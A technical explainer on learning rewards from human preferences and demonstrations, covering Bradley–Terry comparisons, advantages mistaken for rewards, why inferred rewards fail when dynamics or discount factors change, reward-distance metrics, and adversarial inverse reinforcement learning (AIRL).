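Arguably, none of this matters for an LLM that answers a prompt and stops. It doesn't choose its prompts, so it has no use for their levels. Sun and colleagues argue that it may not need the sizes of the differences either. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. In over 12,000 runs with six LLMs, they compared Bradley–Terry with a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer will win. Sun and van der Schaar report that such classifiers often do better when the annotations are noisy.

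This reply is right about choosing among answers to a single prompt. But training changes one set of weights that produces the answers to all prompts, so improving one answer may make another worse. Each prompt's reward level still drops out, because every version of the LLM faces the same prompts, but the sizes of the reward differences between answers now matter. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that learns only which of two answers is better can always find the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 units each and wins two comparisons out of three. Such trade-offs occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training, 27% had a higher loss than at the start.

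Bradley–Terry could recover the size of an improvement if people made fewer mistakes when more was at stake. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this holds across prompts. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry gives both improvements about the same weight. They asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer in more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. The model trained on amounts had the advantage of learning from the kind of data it had to predict, and the payments were hypothetical, but the gap suggests that comparisons alone leave out much of how strongly people feel.

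Comparing answers to different prompts might also fix the levels. Sun and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require both answers to share a prompt. They recommend mixing prompts because the answers then tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to judge. To inform the choice between A and B, however, the annotator would have to judge how good it is to be in each situation. Someone comparing an answer about a recipe with one about tax is more likely to judge how well each answers its own question.

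### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If the task continues after the behaviour that people judge, they may also consider what is likely to follow. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two models of how people compare short segments of behaviour. In the usual model, people add up the rewards within each segment. In the alternative, they judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. An earlier study by Knox and others found that the alternative fitted human preferences better.

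The alternative model uses the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. If people judge segments this way but the learner assumes the usual model, the function it learns as a reward is an estimate of the advantage.

Knox and colleagues prove that using an exact advantage as a reward still gives the right optimal policies. The highest reward in every state is 0, so no policy can collect more than 0, and one that always takes an action with reward 0 is optimal whatever the discount factor. For the delivery robot, the advantage is the shaped reward produced by using the optimal values as potentials. In small grid worlds, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

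But advantages contain no information about how valuable a state is, because the best action always gets 0. The advantages are (0, −1) in both A and B. An agent that adds the rewards for the earlier choice to these advantages gets at most 2 for going to A and 0 for going to B, so it makes the same mistake as before.

An estimated advantage can also lead to poor performance in the original task. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the highest value in a state may be above or below 0. If the agent can collect a positive total by going round a loop, it has a reason never to finish. If every loop has a negative total, it has a reason to finish as soon as possible, even when it should carry on. Across 1,080 training runs, these two conditions were good predictors of poor performance. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by including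 segments that run past the end of the episode, where all rewards are 0, but the highest values were still not exactly 0.

They also use the advantage to explain why the training method for ChatGPT and Llama 2 can treat each turn of a conversation as a separate problem, as if the discount factor were 0. This is hard to justify if the scores given to replies are rewards, which should be added up over the conversation. If the scores are advantages, picking the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct. For example, a clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately, but an annotator may prefer it because it should lead to a better answer later. Its score then already includes that expected benefit.

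The annotator's expectation about what happens next may be mistaken. *Choice between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants an agent to reach a treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure, so they prefer that it step left. A learner that knows the grid, and assumes the person does too, infers a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead model a segment's score as its rewards plus a separate value for its final state. This value captures what the person expects to happen next, so the learner can recover the reward even if the expectation is wrong. The guarantee depends on two axioms, one of which requires the person's judgements of segments to be consistent with their long-run preferences.

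### Agents that take many steps

Zhang and colleagues contrast the one-step setting with the work of LLM agents, which search the web, run code and talk to users over many steps. An agent's actions change the state, the agent sees only part of that state, and tool results and user replies are uncertain.

Such an agent needs to know the levels of states because its actions affect which states it reaches. For example, a coding agent might either write up its fix immediately or run the tests first. Skipping the tests earns 2 points for saving time and leads to state A, where the agent can only deliver untested code. Running them leads to state B, where it can deliver code that works. In each state, annotators compare a clear final message with a confusing one and prefer the clear one by the same margin. If the true rewards are those in the earlier example, a reward model trained on these comparisons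 gives (1, 0) in both states, so an agent that maximizes its total score skips the tests to gain the 2 points.

The sizes of preferences matter too, since the agent may have to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster.

Annotators could compare complete runs from the same starting point, including the decision whether to test. Those comparisons would provide evidence about the difference between A and B that comparisons of final messages lack. Knox and colleagues note that the advantage approach also extends to segments with several turns of dialogue. However, an advantage learned this way depends on the tools and users the annotators had in mind when they judged the runs. If the tests become slower or less reliable, the best decision may change while the learned advantage stays the same.

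## Why does a reward that fits one environment fail in another?

A reward learned in one environment can contain hidden information about where actions lead in that environment. When the dynamics change, that information becomes wrong, but the agent keeps acting on it.

### When two destinations swap

An agent in state s has two actions. Action a leads to state X, and action b leads to state Y. The agent then acts once more and the episode ends. Acting in Y gives a reward of 1, every other action gives 0, and there is no discounting, so the expert chooses b.

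Shaping this reward with a potential of 1 on Y and 0 elsewhere adds 1 for moving into Y and subtracts 1 for acting in Y, so acting in Y now gives a reward of 0. If the learned reward is a function of state and action, the added 1 is assigned to b, the action that led to Y. The learned reward is then 1 for choosing b in s and 0 afterward. Both actions have the same total reward as under the true reward, so no demonstration can rule out the learned one.

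Then someone swaps the destinations, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X.

| | Total for a | Total for b |
|---|---|---|
| Original destinations, true reward | 0 | 1 |
| Original destinations, learned reward on state and action | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped destinations, true reward | 1 | 0 |
| Swapped destinations, learned reward on state and action | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped destinations, shaped reward on next states | 1 | 0 |

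The agent still chooses b, ends up in X and earns nothing. In the last row, the shaped reward is 1 for arriving in Y, whichever action led there, and the agent correctly switches to a, so shaping alone does not cause the failure.

The harm comes from averaging the shaping term over the old dynamics to get a reward on state and action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this conversion out. It turns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) into γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where the average uses the transition probabilities of the environment in which the expert acted. Call these P₀ and the new ones P₁. Compared with a correct shaping term for the new environment, the old one is off by

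γ (E₀[Φ(s′)] − E₁[Φ(s′)])

where E₀ and E₁ are averages under P₀ and P₁. In the example, this adds 1 to b and takes 1 away from a, which is just enough to reverse the true preference.

The form of the learned reward does not reveal this problem. Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, any shaping term can be rewritten as a function of state and action, because the current state and action determine the next state.

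### Rewards that depend on the next state

Letting the reward depend on the next state instead also allows S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes while keeping their average the same in the old environment. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that a reward can fit the expert perfectly in the old environment and have any combination of averages in the new one, for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the two.

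The proof solves two equations. For a given state and action, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each next state. The list's average must match the true reward's when weighted by the old probabilities, and must equal the chosen number when weighted by the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

The delivery robot's wet floor makes a good example. The chance of slipping on the first move of the short route was 10%, and the average reward for that move was −5. Suppose the floor gets wetter and the chance rises to 20%. If y is the reward for getting past safely and x the reward for falling, we can ask for an average of 10 on the wetter floor:

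0.9y + 0.1x = −5 and 0.8y + 0.2x = 10

The solution is y = −20 and x = 130. This reward fits everything the expert did on the original wet floor. On the wetter floor, the short route is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 17.2 under this reward, far above the corridor's 7.29. The true value of the short route is now −2.8, so the robot earns about 10 points less by taking it than by taking the corridor.

A reward that fits the expert in one environment can fail in another even if the dynamics differ only slightly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no standard model of the expert guarantees exactly the right optimal policies once the dynamics change. They presumed that the policies would still be similar if the two environments were similar, and left the question for later work. In 2024, they found that there is no such guarantee. They measured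 the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two rewards rank policies in opposite ways. Whatever the true reward is, the rewards that fit the expert include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, even if the dynamics differ in only one state.

The proof uses a reward R† that averages to zero under the old dynamics but makes some policies better than others under the new ones. If R is the true reward, then R + αR† fits the expert for every number α. Under the new dynamics, R† determines how the sum ranks policies when α is very large, and the ranking is almost reversed when α is very negative.

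A slippery grid illustrates this. An agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One possible reward is 1 for any move that ends further right. Another is −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal. Both average 1 for trying to go right. Both also reverse their signs for leftward moves, so they average −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent never moves diagonally, so it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

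These proofs don't apply if the learned and true rewards both depend only on the state and action, since S′-redistribution is then impossible. But such a reward can still include shaping averaged over the old dynamics, which was enough to cause the failure with the swapped destinations.

### Changing the discount factor

A new discount factor causes problems even when the shaping term depends on next states, because the term includes γ. For the robot on the dry floor with γ = 0.9, a potential of −50 at the top of the stairs makes the reward −45 for the first move of the short route and 60 for the second. The return is still −45 + 0.9 × 60 = 9.

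With γ = 0.8, the same rewards give the short route a value of −45 + 0.8 × 60 = 3. The corridor gives 10 × 0.8³ = 5.12, so the robot takes the corridor, although the short route is worth 8 under the true reward.

In general, a potential of X on an intermediate state changes the return of a path through that state in proportion to (γ₁ − γ₂)X, where γ₁ is the old discount factor and γ₂ the new one. Skalse and Abate use this to prove their second impossibility theorem. As long as the agent's actions affect where it goes, it can visit some state more or less often. A large enough potential on that state makes the discounting error outweigh the rest of the reward. So for any two different discount factors, some reward that fits the expert has the wrong optimal policies, and some pairs of fitting rewards are again almost opposites.

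The theorem can fail for a restricted set of rewards. If the learner knows that only one transition has a non-zero reward, for example, it can rule out all of these shaped versions.

### Changing the starting state

In this theory, a reward can transfer to any starting distribution, which Skalse and Abate call trivial to guarantee. Neither shaping nor S′-redistribution changes how policies rank from any given state, so the ranking stays the same however often the agent starts in each state.

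However, they assume that the expert could reach every state from the original starting states and that the learner knows the expert's whole policy. This assumption fails for the robot that starts at the foot of the stairs, where no demonstration has passed. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reachable states differ greatly between the old and new environments, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's built-in biases.

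### How much of the reward must the learner know?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give an exact condition for transfer to nearby dynamics. They consider rewards on states and actions, tasks that never end, and an expert with entropy regularisation or something similar. They allow the new dynamics to be anything in a neighbourhood of the old ones, however small, and any safety limits on the agent to change too. Under these assumptions, all the rewards that fit the expert lead to the same behaviour as the true reward if and only if each differs from it only by a constant. They later restated the result for any full-dimensional set of dynamics, meaning a set that contains some transition probabilities and all sufficiently similar ones.

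Their proof uses two environments in the neighbourhood to which only the true reward plus a constant transfers. The formula for the shaping error shows why. Suppose the learned reward includes a potential that differs between two next states, and a new environment makes one action in one state lead slightly more often to one of them and slightly less often to the other. The reward is then wrong only for that action in that state, so a noisy agent takes the action too often or too rarely. Only a potential that is equal in all states never causes such an error, and it adds the same constant to every reward.

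A single environment leaves one free number for each state, so it can never meet this condition when there are at least two states and the learner has no other information about the reward.

The condition is so strict because the dynamics may change in any way. If only the slipperiness of one patch of floor can change, errors in the potential matter only if they differ between the outcomes of crossing that patch. The condition also requires the new agent's action probabilities to be exactly right. An agent that always takes the best action would do equally well with a reward twice as large, but the doubled reward fails the theorem's condition.

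Safety limits also make rewards harder to infer. In an example from the same paper, an expert with temperature 1 chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without restrictions, it takes the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps this at 75%, so it takes that action exactly 75% of the time. It would do the same if the better action's reward were 3 or 10, so a learner that knows about the rule can find only a lower bound on the difference between the rewards. A learner that doesn't know about the rule would infer a difference of log 3, or about 1.1. If the rule is later lifted, an agent trained on that inferred reward still takes the better action only 75% of the time.

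### Small changes in the dynamics

These results concern exact transfer or the worst possible reward. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward learned from a single expert does transfer to similar dynamics if the designer accepts a small loss and knows roughly how large rewards can be.

Shaping terms provide a way to measure how similar two environments are. For dynamics P, let U_P be the set of all shaping terms v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. U_P is a subspace of the space of all rewards, with one dimension per state, and its orientation depends on P. An unwanted shaping term from the old environment, which has dynamics P₀, lies in U_P₀. In the new environment, only the component of that term orthogonal to the new subspace can change which policies are optimal.

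Principal angles describe how two such subspaces are tilted relative to each other. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until no dimensions are left. As a formula, the i-th angle satisfies

cos θᵢ = max ⟨v, w⟩

where v and w are vectors of length 1, one from each subspace, and each is perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from its own subspace. The first angle is always 0, because adding a constant is harmless under any dynamics and so both subspaces contain the constants. The largest angle, θ_max, limits how far any shaping term from one environment can stick out in the other.

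As a small example, suppose a robot moves between two rooms by pressing buttons. From either room, the left button takes it to the left room and the right button to the right room. With γ = 0.9, swapping the buttons gives principal angles of 0 and 84 degrees between the old and new dynamics. If each button instead sends the robot to the wrong room 10% of the time, the larger angle is about 6 degrees, and with errors 1% of the time it is about 0.6 degrees.

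Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the angles are always small when the dynamics are similar. With n states and k actions, sin θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) times √(n/k) times the size of the change in the transition probabilities. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens quickly for agents that plan far ahead.

Their theorem on local transfer bounds the suboptimality of the learned reward in the new environment by

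ε = (2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max}

Here ε̂ is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward in the old environment. It is 0 if the reward fits perfectly. D is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards. The constants η and σ depend on the regularisation and the problem.

The proof first shows that if the expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward, that reward differs from the true one by a shaping term plus a remainder of length at most √(2ε̂/σ). The shaping term has length at most D, so the part of it that no longer acts as shaping in the new environment has length at most D sin θ_max. The sum of these two bounds limits the error that can affect behavior there, and the loss is at most the square of this sum divided by 2η. If the fit is perfect, halving sin θ_max therefore cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter.

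### Why the two kinds of result are compatible

In the example with two destinations, a small change in the environment can make a reward fail if the size of rewards isn't limited. Suppose the destinations swap in 1% of runs, and the agent can't tell when. Under the true reward, b is worth 0.99 and a is worth 0.01. A potential of −100 on Y produces a reward that fits the original environment but gives −100 for choosing b and 101 for acting in Y. With the swaps, the value of b under this reward is −100 + 0.99 × 101 = −0.01 and the value of a is 0.01 × 101 = 1.01, so the agent chooses a, which is wrong in 99% of runs.

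A mistake like this requires very large rewards that almost cancel. If the learner considers only rewards between −10 and 10, a reward that fits a noisy expert can favour *a* only if the destinations swap in more than 2.5% of runs. Likewise, changing the robot's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 would send it into the corridor only if the potential at the top of the stairs were below about −185. In Skalse and Abate's impossibility proofs, α can grow without limit, whereas the local guarantee caps the size of all rewards through D.

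Whether a reward transfers also depends on how much error is acceptable. Even a tiny change in the dynamics usually produces a non-zero angle, which makes the agent's action probabilities slightly wrong. Exact transfer then fails, as the 2023 theorem implies, but the loss may be too small to matter.

The guarantee also depends on regularisation. An expert that never errs reveals much less about the reward through its behaviour, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult in that case without further assumptions. They also assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, which holds, for instance, if episodes can start in any state.

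In practice, the guarantee may be weak. For an entropy-regularised expert, the paper's lower bound on σ shrinks exponentially as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows, and it shrinks faster when the temperature τ is low. One factor in the constants is exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward. With R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million, so the learner would need an extremely accurate fit before the bound became useful. The paper describes its conditions as sufficient in the worst case and leaves open whether the constants could be much smaller.

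Demonstrations in an environment can reveal part of the reward, which Villin and colleagues call the environment's identifiable subspace. A few demonstrations are enough to detect changes within this subspace that would alter the expert's behaviour a lot, but the learner needs many to estimate the parts of the reward that barely affect it. With too few demonstrations, the learned reward can therefore cause a large loss in a new environment where the best policy depends heavily on those parts, even if unlimited data would have been enough to avoid it.

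### How estimation errors carry over

The learner usually has to estimate both the dynamics and the expert's policy from samples. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, worked out what this does to the set of feasible rewards for an optimal expert. They proved that for every reward r in the exact set, the estimated set contains a reward r̂ such that

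|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ ζ(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s, but the learner believes it does] + γ |Σ (P − P̂)(s′ | s, a) V(s′)|

The sum runs over next states s′, and P̂ is the estimated dynamics. V is the expert's value function under r, and ζ(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the expert's choice. The first term counts only when the condition in the bracket after the 1 is true. The second term has the same form as the shaping error from the swapped destinations, with the estimated dynamics in place of the new ones. If the learner assigns 0.01 too much probability to a state worth 10 points more than the alternative, and γ = 0.9, the second term is 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09.

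*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* covers tasks with no fixed end. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the bound for finite horizons, and *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the bound to several agents acting together.

But the bound compares whole sets of rewards. An algorithm picks one reward from the estimated set, and a matching bound in the other direction shows only that some reward in the exact set is close to the chosen one. That nearby reward might still fail in the new environment. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. They consider this unavoidable when the learner has watched an optimal expert in only one environment. The assumption is false for the swapped destinations, where a reward of 1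 for b is feasible before the swap but not after it. Their analysis assumes that rewards in the exact set transfer, and shows only how estimation errors affect that transfer.

Given that assumption, they bound the loss in two steps. Reward errors matter most for the states and actions that the agent visits often in the new environment, and they accumulate over the remaining steps. If two rewards differ by at most 0.09 everywhere and the new discount factor is 0.9, the optimal Q-values differ by at most 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Their second bound multiplies this by 2/(1 − 0.9), so the loss is at most 18. This bound is very loose, because no policy can lose more than 20 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Comparing policy values directly gives a tighter bound. The value of each policy changes by at most 0.9, so choosing a policy with the wrong reward loses at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. Both bounds measure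 the loss under the nearby feasible reward, which may not be the expert's actual reward.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers have also tried to measure directly how far a learned reward is from the true one. Simply subtracting one from the other is misleading, so several methods first convert each reward to a standard form that removes the effect of shaping, then compare the results in a way that ignores scale.

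*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions. It removes shaping by averaging rewards over a fixed distribution of states and actions chosen by the user, then calculates how strongly the standardised rewards correlate across many transitions. EPIC doesn't require knowing the dynamics of either environment, so it is convenient when the new one is unknown. But because it samples states and next states independently, it also compares rewards for impossible moves, such as a robot jumping from one end of a building to the other. A learned reward can be arbitrary on such moves without affecting behaviour.

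*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which reduces this problem. DARD uses an approximate model of the dynamics to standardise the rewards, so the comparison stays close to transitions that can actually occur. Using it for a new environment requires at least a rough model of where actions lead there.

The impossibility theorems of Skalse and Abate use STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions. STARC removes shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward, scales the results to the same length, and measures the distance between them. Geometrically, this amounts to measuring the angle between the two rewards after discarding everything that doesn't affect how they rank policies. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimising one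 reward when the other is the true one. Calculating it requires the environment's transition probabilities and discount factor.

For the two destinations, the STARC distance between the true reward and the reward given for b is 0 before the swap and 1 after it. EPIC gives the same number, between 0 and 1, for both environments because it doesn't depend on where the actions lead. All three methods also require the true reward, so researchers can use them only on test problems where it is known.

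## Can assumptions about the reward make it transfer?

The expert's policy in a single environment leaves one number per state of the reward undetermined, so a learner that has seen no other environment needs more information. An assumption about the reward might provide it. For example, a state-only reward has just one entry per state, so the expert's policy might be enough to determine it.

### Learning a reward from a classifier

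Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea, usually called AIRL. It trains a policy to behave like the expert, alongside a classifier, the discriminator, that estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

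Here π is the current policy and f is a learned function. In each round, the algorithm collects trajectories with the policy, trains the discriminator to tell them from the expert's, and improves the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. Substituting the formula for D turns this reward into f(s, a) − log π(a | s). On average, the second term is the entropy bonus with τ = 1, so the policy learns as an entropy-regularised agent with reward f.

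Suppose the delivery robot's policy takes the stairs half the time, while the expert takes them 84.7% of the time. If f already equals the logarithm of the expert's probabilities, the training reward is log(0.847/0.5) = 0.53 for the stairs and log(0.153/0.5) = −1.18 for the corridor, so training makes the policy take the stairs more often. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator cannot distinguish their actions, so D is 1/2 everywhere and f(s, a) = log π(a | s).

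This f is the feasible reward with v = 0, which attributes everything to immediate reward. Fu and colleagues call it "entangled" with the dynamics because it scores each action by what the expert did in the training environment. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator with no special form. The discriminator ends up outputting 1/2 for every move, so GAIL yields a reusable policy but no reusable reward.

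### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term h has the form of a shaping potential, so it can account for the part of the expert's behaviour that comes from looking ahead. After training, the designer discards h and keeps g as the reward.

The aim is to learn a reward that is disentangled with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, meaning that both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. This is exact transfer, with ε = 0.

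They prove that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward is state-only, the dynamics are deterministic and the environment meets a condition called decomposability. The proof also assumes that training reaches its ideal end point, where f = log π. For an entropy-regularised expert in a deterministic environment, log π(a | s) equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

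for every possible move from s to s′. If we collect the terms in s′ on one side, we get γ[h(s′) − V(s′)], which must equal something that depends only on s. The difference h − V is therefore the same for all states that the agent can reach from s in one step. Decomposability extends this to the whole environment. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them, and the condition requires all states to be linked. Then h − V is a constant c everywhere, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

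### What goes wrong without each condition

The delivery robot's building isn't decomposable. To make the reward state-only, suppose the robot earns 10 for being at the dock, one step after it arrives. The short route is then worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the corridor 0.656 × 10 = 6.56, a difference of 1.54. A reward of 1.71 at the top of the stairs and 0 everywhere else produces the same difference, since 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.54. It therefore explains the expert's behavior equally well. But if someone walls off the bottom of the stairs, so that only the corridor leads to the dock, a robot following this second reward still heads for the stairs.

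The condition fails because the robot can't stand still or turn back. The top of the stairs is linked to the corridor entrance, but neither is linked to the dock. If the robot could wait at any point and walk in both directions, every state would be linked to its neighbours and the false reward would no longer fit.

The argument can fail when transitions are random, even if all states are linked. Suppose that in each state, every action gives the same distribution over next states. The expert's choices then don't affect where it goes, so they give no information about which states it prefers, and any state-only reward fits. Fu and colleagues state one of their theorems for all decomposable dynamics, but this example shows that the theorem also needs deterministic transitions or a similar condition. Random transitions also cause a problem for the discriminator, because h(s′) then varies by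 chance while log π(a | s) does not.

The learned reward must also not depend on actions. When two destinations swapped, a reward that depended on actions kept sending the agent to the wrong one. Fu and colleagues use a version in which the agent goes back and forth forever, so its losses grow without limit. They also claim the converse: if the true reward is state-only, any reward that transfers to all dynamics must be state-only too. This is too strong when rewards can depend on the next state. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward never changes the optimal policy, whatever the dynamics, but makes the reward depend on the next state as well as the current one.

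### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings, using experts they had trained on known rewards. They began with random MDPs of 16 states and 4 actions, in which the agent earned a reward only for acting in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. After they replaced the transition probabilities, a new policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal. When the learned reward depended on both states and actions, the new policy did only slightly better than random.

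In the next test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it to go around on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. State-action rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked. The copied GAIL policy scored −29.9, where higher is better. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single moves, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

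The last test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, then trained a new policy on each learned reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
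| Copying the GAIL policy | −58.8 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that was not in the demonstrations. It did not move forwards with any of the alternatives, including AIRL with a state-action reward. But the ant trained on the state-only reward scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward.

These results support the theory's main prediction, that restricting the reward to states makes it transfer. However, the tasks suited this restriction, since reaching a place and moving forwards are both goals that can be defined by the state alone. The simplicity of g may also have helped, because in the maze and ant tests it was linear while h was a neural network.

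Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower the score even when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811.2 for the expert. One likely reason is that the usual reward for this task includes a penalty for large actions. The drop was much smaller on three other tasks. On the intact ant, for example, the score fell from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3.

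### Does the training algorithm matter?

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the cause was the algorithm AIRL uses to train its policy. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from data collected by the current policy, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses older data and adds an entropy bonus. SAC was better for imitation, learning faster than PPO and coming close to the expert's performance on four simulated movement tasks with five random seeds each.

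The ranking was reversed for transfer. The researchers ran five tests: three between different mazes, one from the normal ant to the disabled ant, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC performed poorly. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy on it with SAC worked best, nearly matching SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards saved at six points late in training all worked about equally well, so the result did not depend on a lucky stopping point.

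The explanation is less convincing than the experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive that AIRL with SAC recovers

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γα E[log π(a′ | s′)]

where α is SAC's temperature and Φ is a potential. The last term depends on the expert's policy and therefore on the old dynamics. But it appears only because the proof gives the learner an entropy bonus and the expert none. If both have the same bonus, as AIRL assumes, the term cancels. AIRL's training reward, f − log π, also contains an entropy bonus already, whichever algorithm optimises it.

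Two of the same researchers and a new co-author drop this explanation in a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024). They instead blame the reuse of old data. An algorithm can weight each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the current and old policies to correct for the difference between them. The ratio averages 1, but its variance grows as the policies diverge, which makes training less stable. However, standard SAC doesn't use these ratios, so the cause remains uncertain. Both papers recommend learning the reward with PPO and then using SAC in the new environment.

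### Which environments reveal a state-only reward?

Both papers also try to replace decomposability with a condition that is easier to satisfy. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows the expert's policy, I the identity matrix and n the number of states. The proposed condition is

rank(P − I) = n − 1

where the rank is the number of independent rows. This holds exactly when the expert always ends up circulating within the same group of states, wherever it starts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example with three states that satisfies decomposability but not the rank condition. The agent can never leave the first or third state, and from the second it goes to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank is 1 instead of 2.

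They write b for the difference between the learned and true rewards and f for an unknown potential, and average over the expert's actions to get b = (γP − I)f. They then set b to zero, let γ approach 1 and use the rank condition to conclude that f is constant. But setting b to zero assumes that the learned reward is correct, which is what they set out to prove.

The condition isn't enough, as the example of a robot that has to switch between two rooms at every step shows. P − I has rank 1, as required, but the robot never chooses where to go, so every state-only reward fits its behaviour. A new robot that uses one of these rewards and can stay in one place may settle in the wrong room. Decomposability rules this case out, because neither room leads to both rooms.

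Zhang, Zhou and Zhou ask how often the rank condition holds when the transition probabilities are unknown. They draw each row of the transition matrix P at random, with all probability distributions equally likely, and study the singular values of P − I, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks different directions. They prove that, with high probability, one singular value is 0 and all the others lie within roughly n^(−1/4) of 1, so the condition holds by a clear margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states showed the same pattern. It persisted when they added barriers by setting some probabilities to zero, although wider barriers moved some singular values further from 1.

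They conclude from this that AIRL's poor transfer is not a fault of the framework itself. But the random matrices are unlike most real environments, because almost every state can lead directly to almost every other, whereas a robot in a building can move only to nearby points. The rank condition also doesn't guarantee recovery, however often it holds, as the two rooms show.

### When the action itself matters

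A more basic objection is that the true reward may not be state-only. People often care about how a job is done as well as the result, since they may want to save effort or rule out certain means. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey covering both economics and machine learning, says that economic applications rarely satisfy AIRL's assumptions because people's utilities depend on their actions.

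Suppose a robot can open a door by turning the handle or by ramming it, and both leave the robot in the same state on the other side. Under any state-only reward, the two actions have the same Q-value, so a noisy agent rams the door half the time. No state-only reward can explain an expert who nearly always turns the handle.

When the actions lead to different places, the mistake is harder to notice. In the example with two destinations, the expert chose b, which led to Y. A state-only learner infers that Y is valuable, and after the swap it chooses a to get there. This is correct if the expert wanted to reach Y. But if the expert chose b because of what b involves, such as asking for permission, the learner should still choose b. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the learner's choice after the swap depends only on its assumption.

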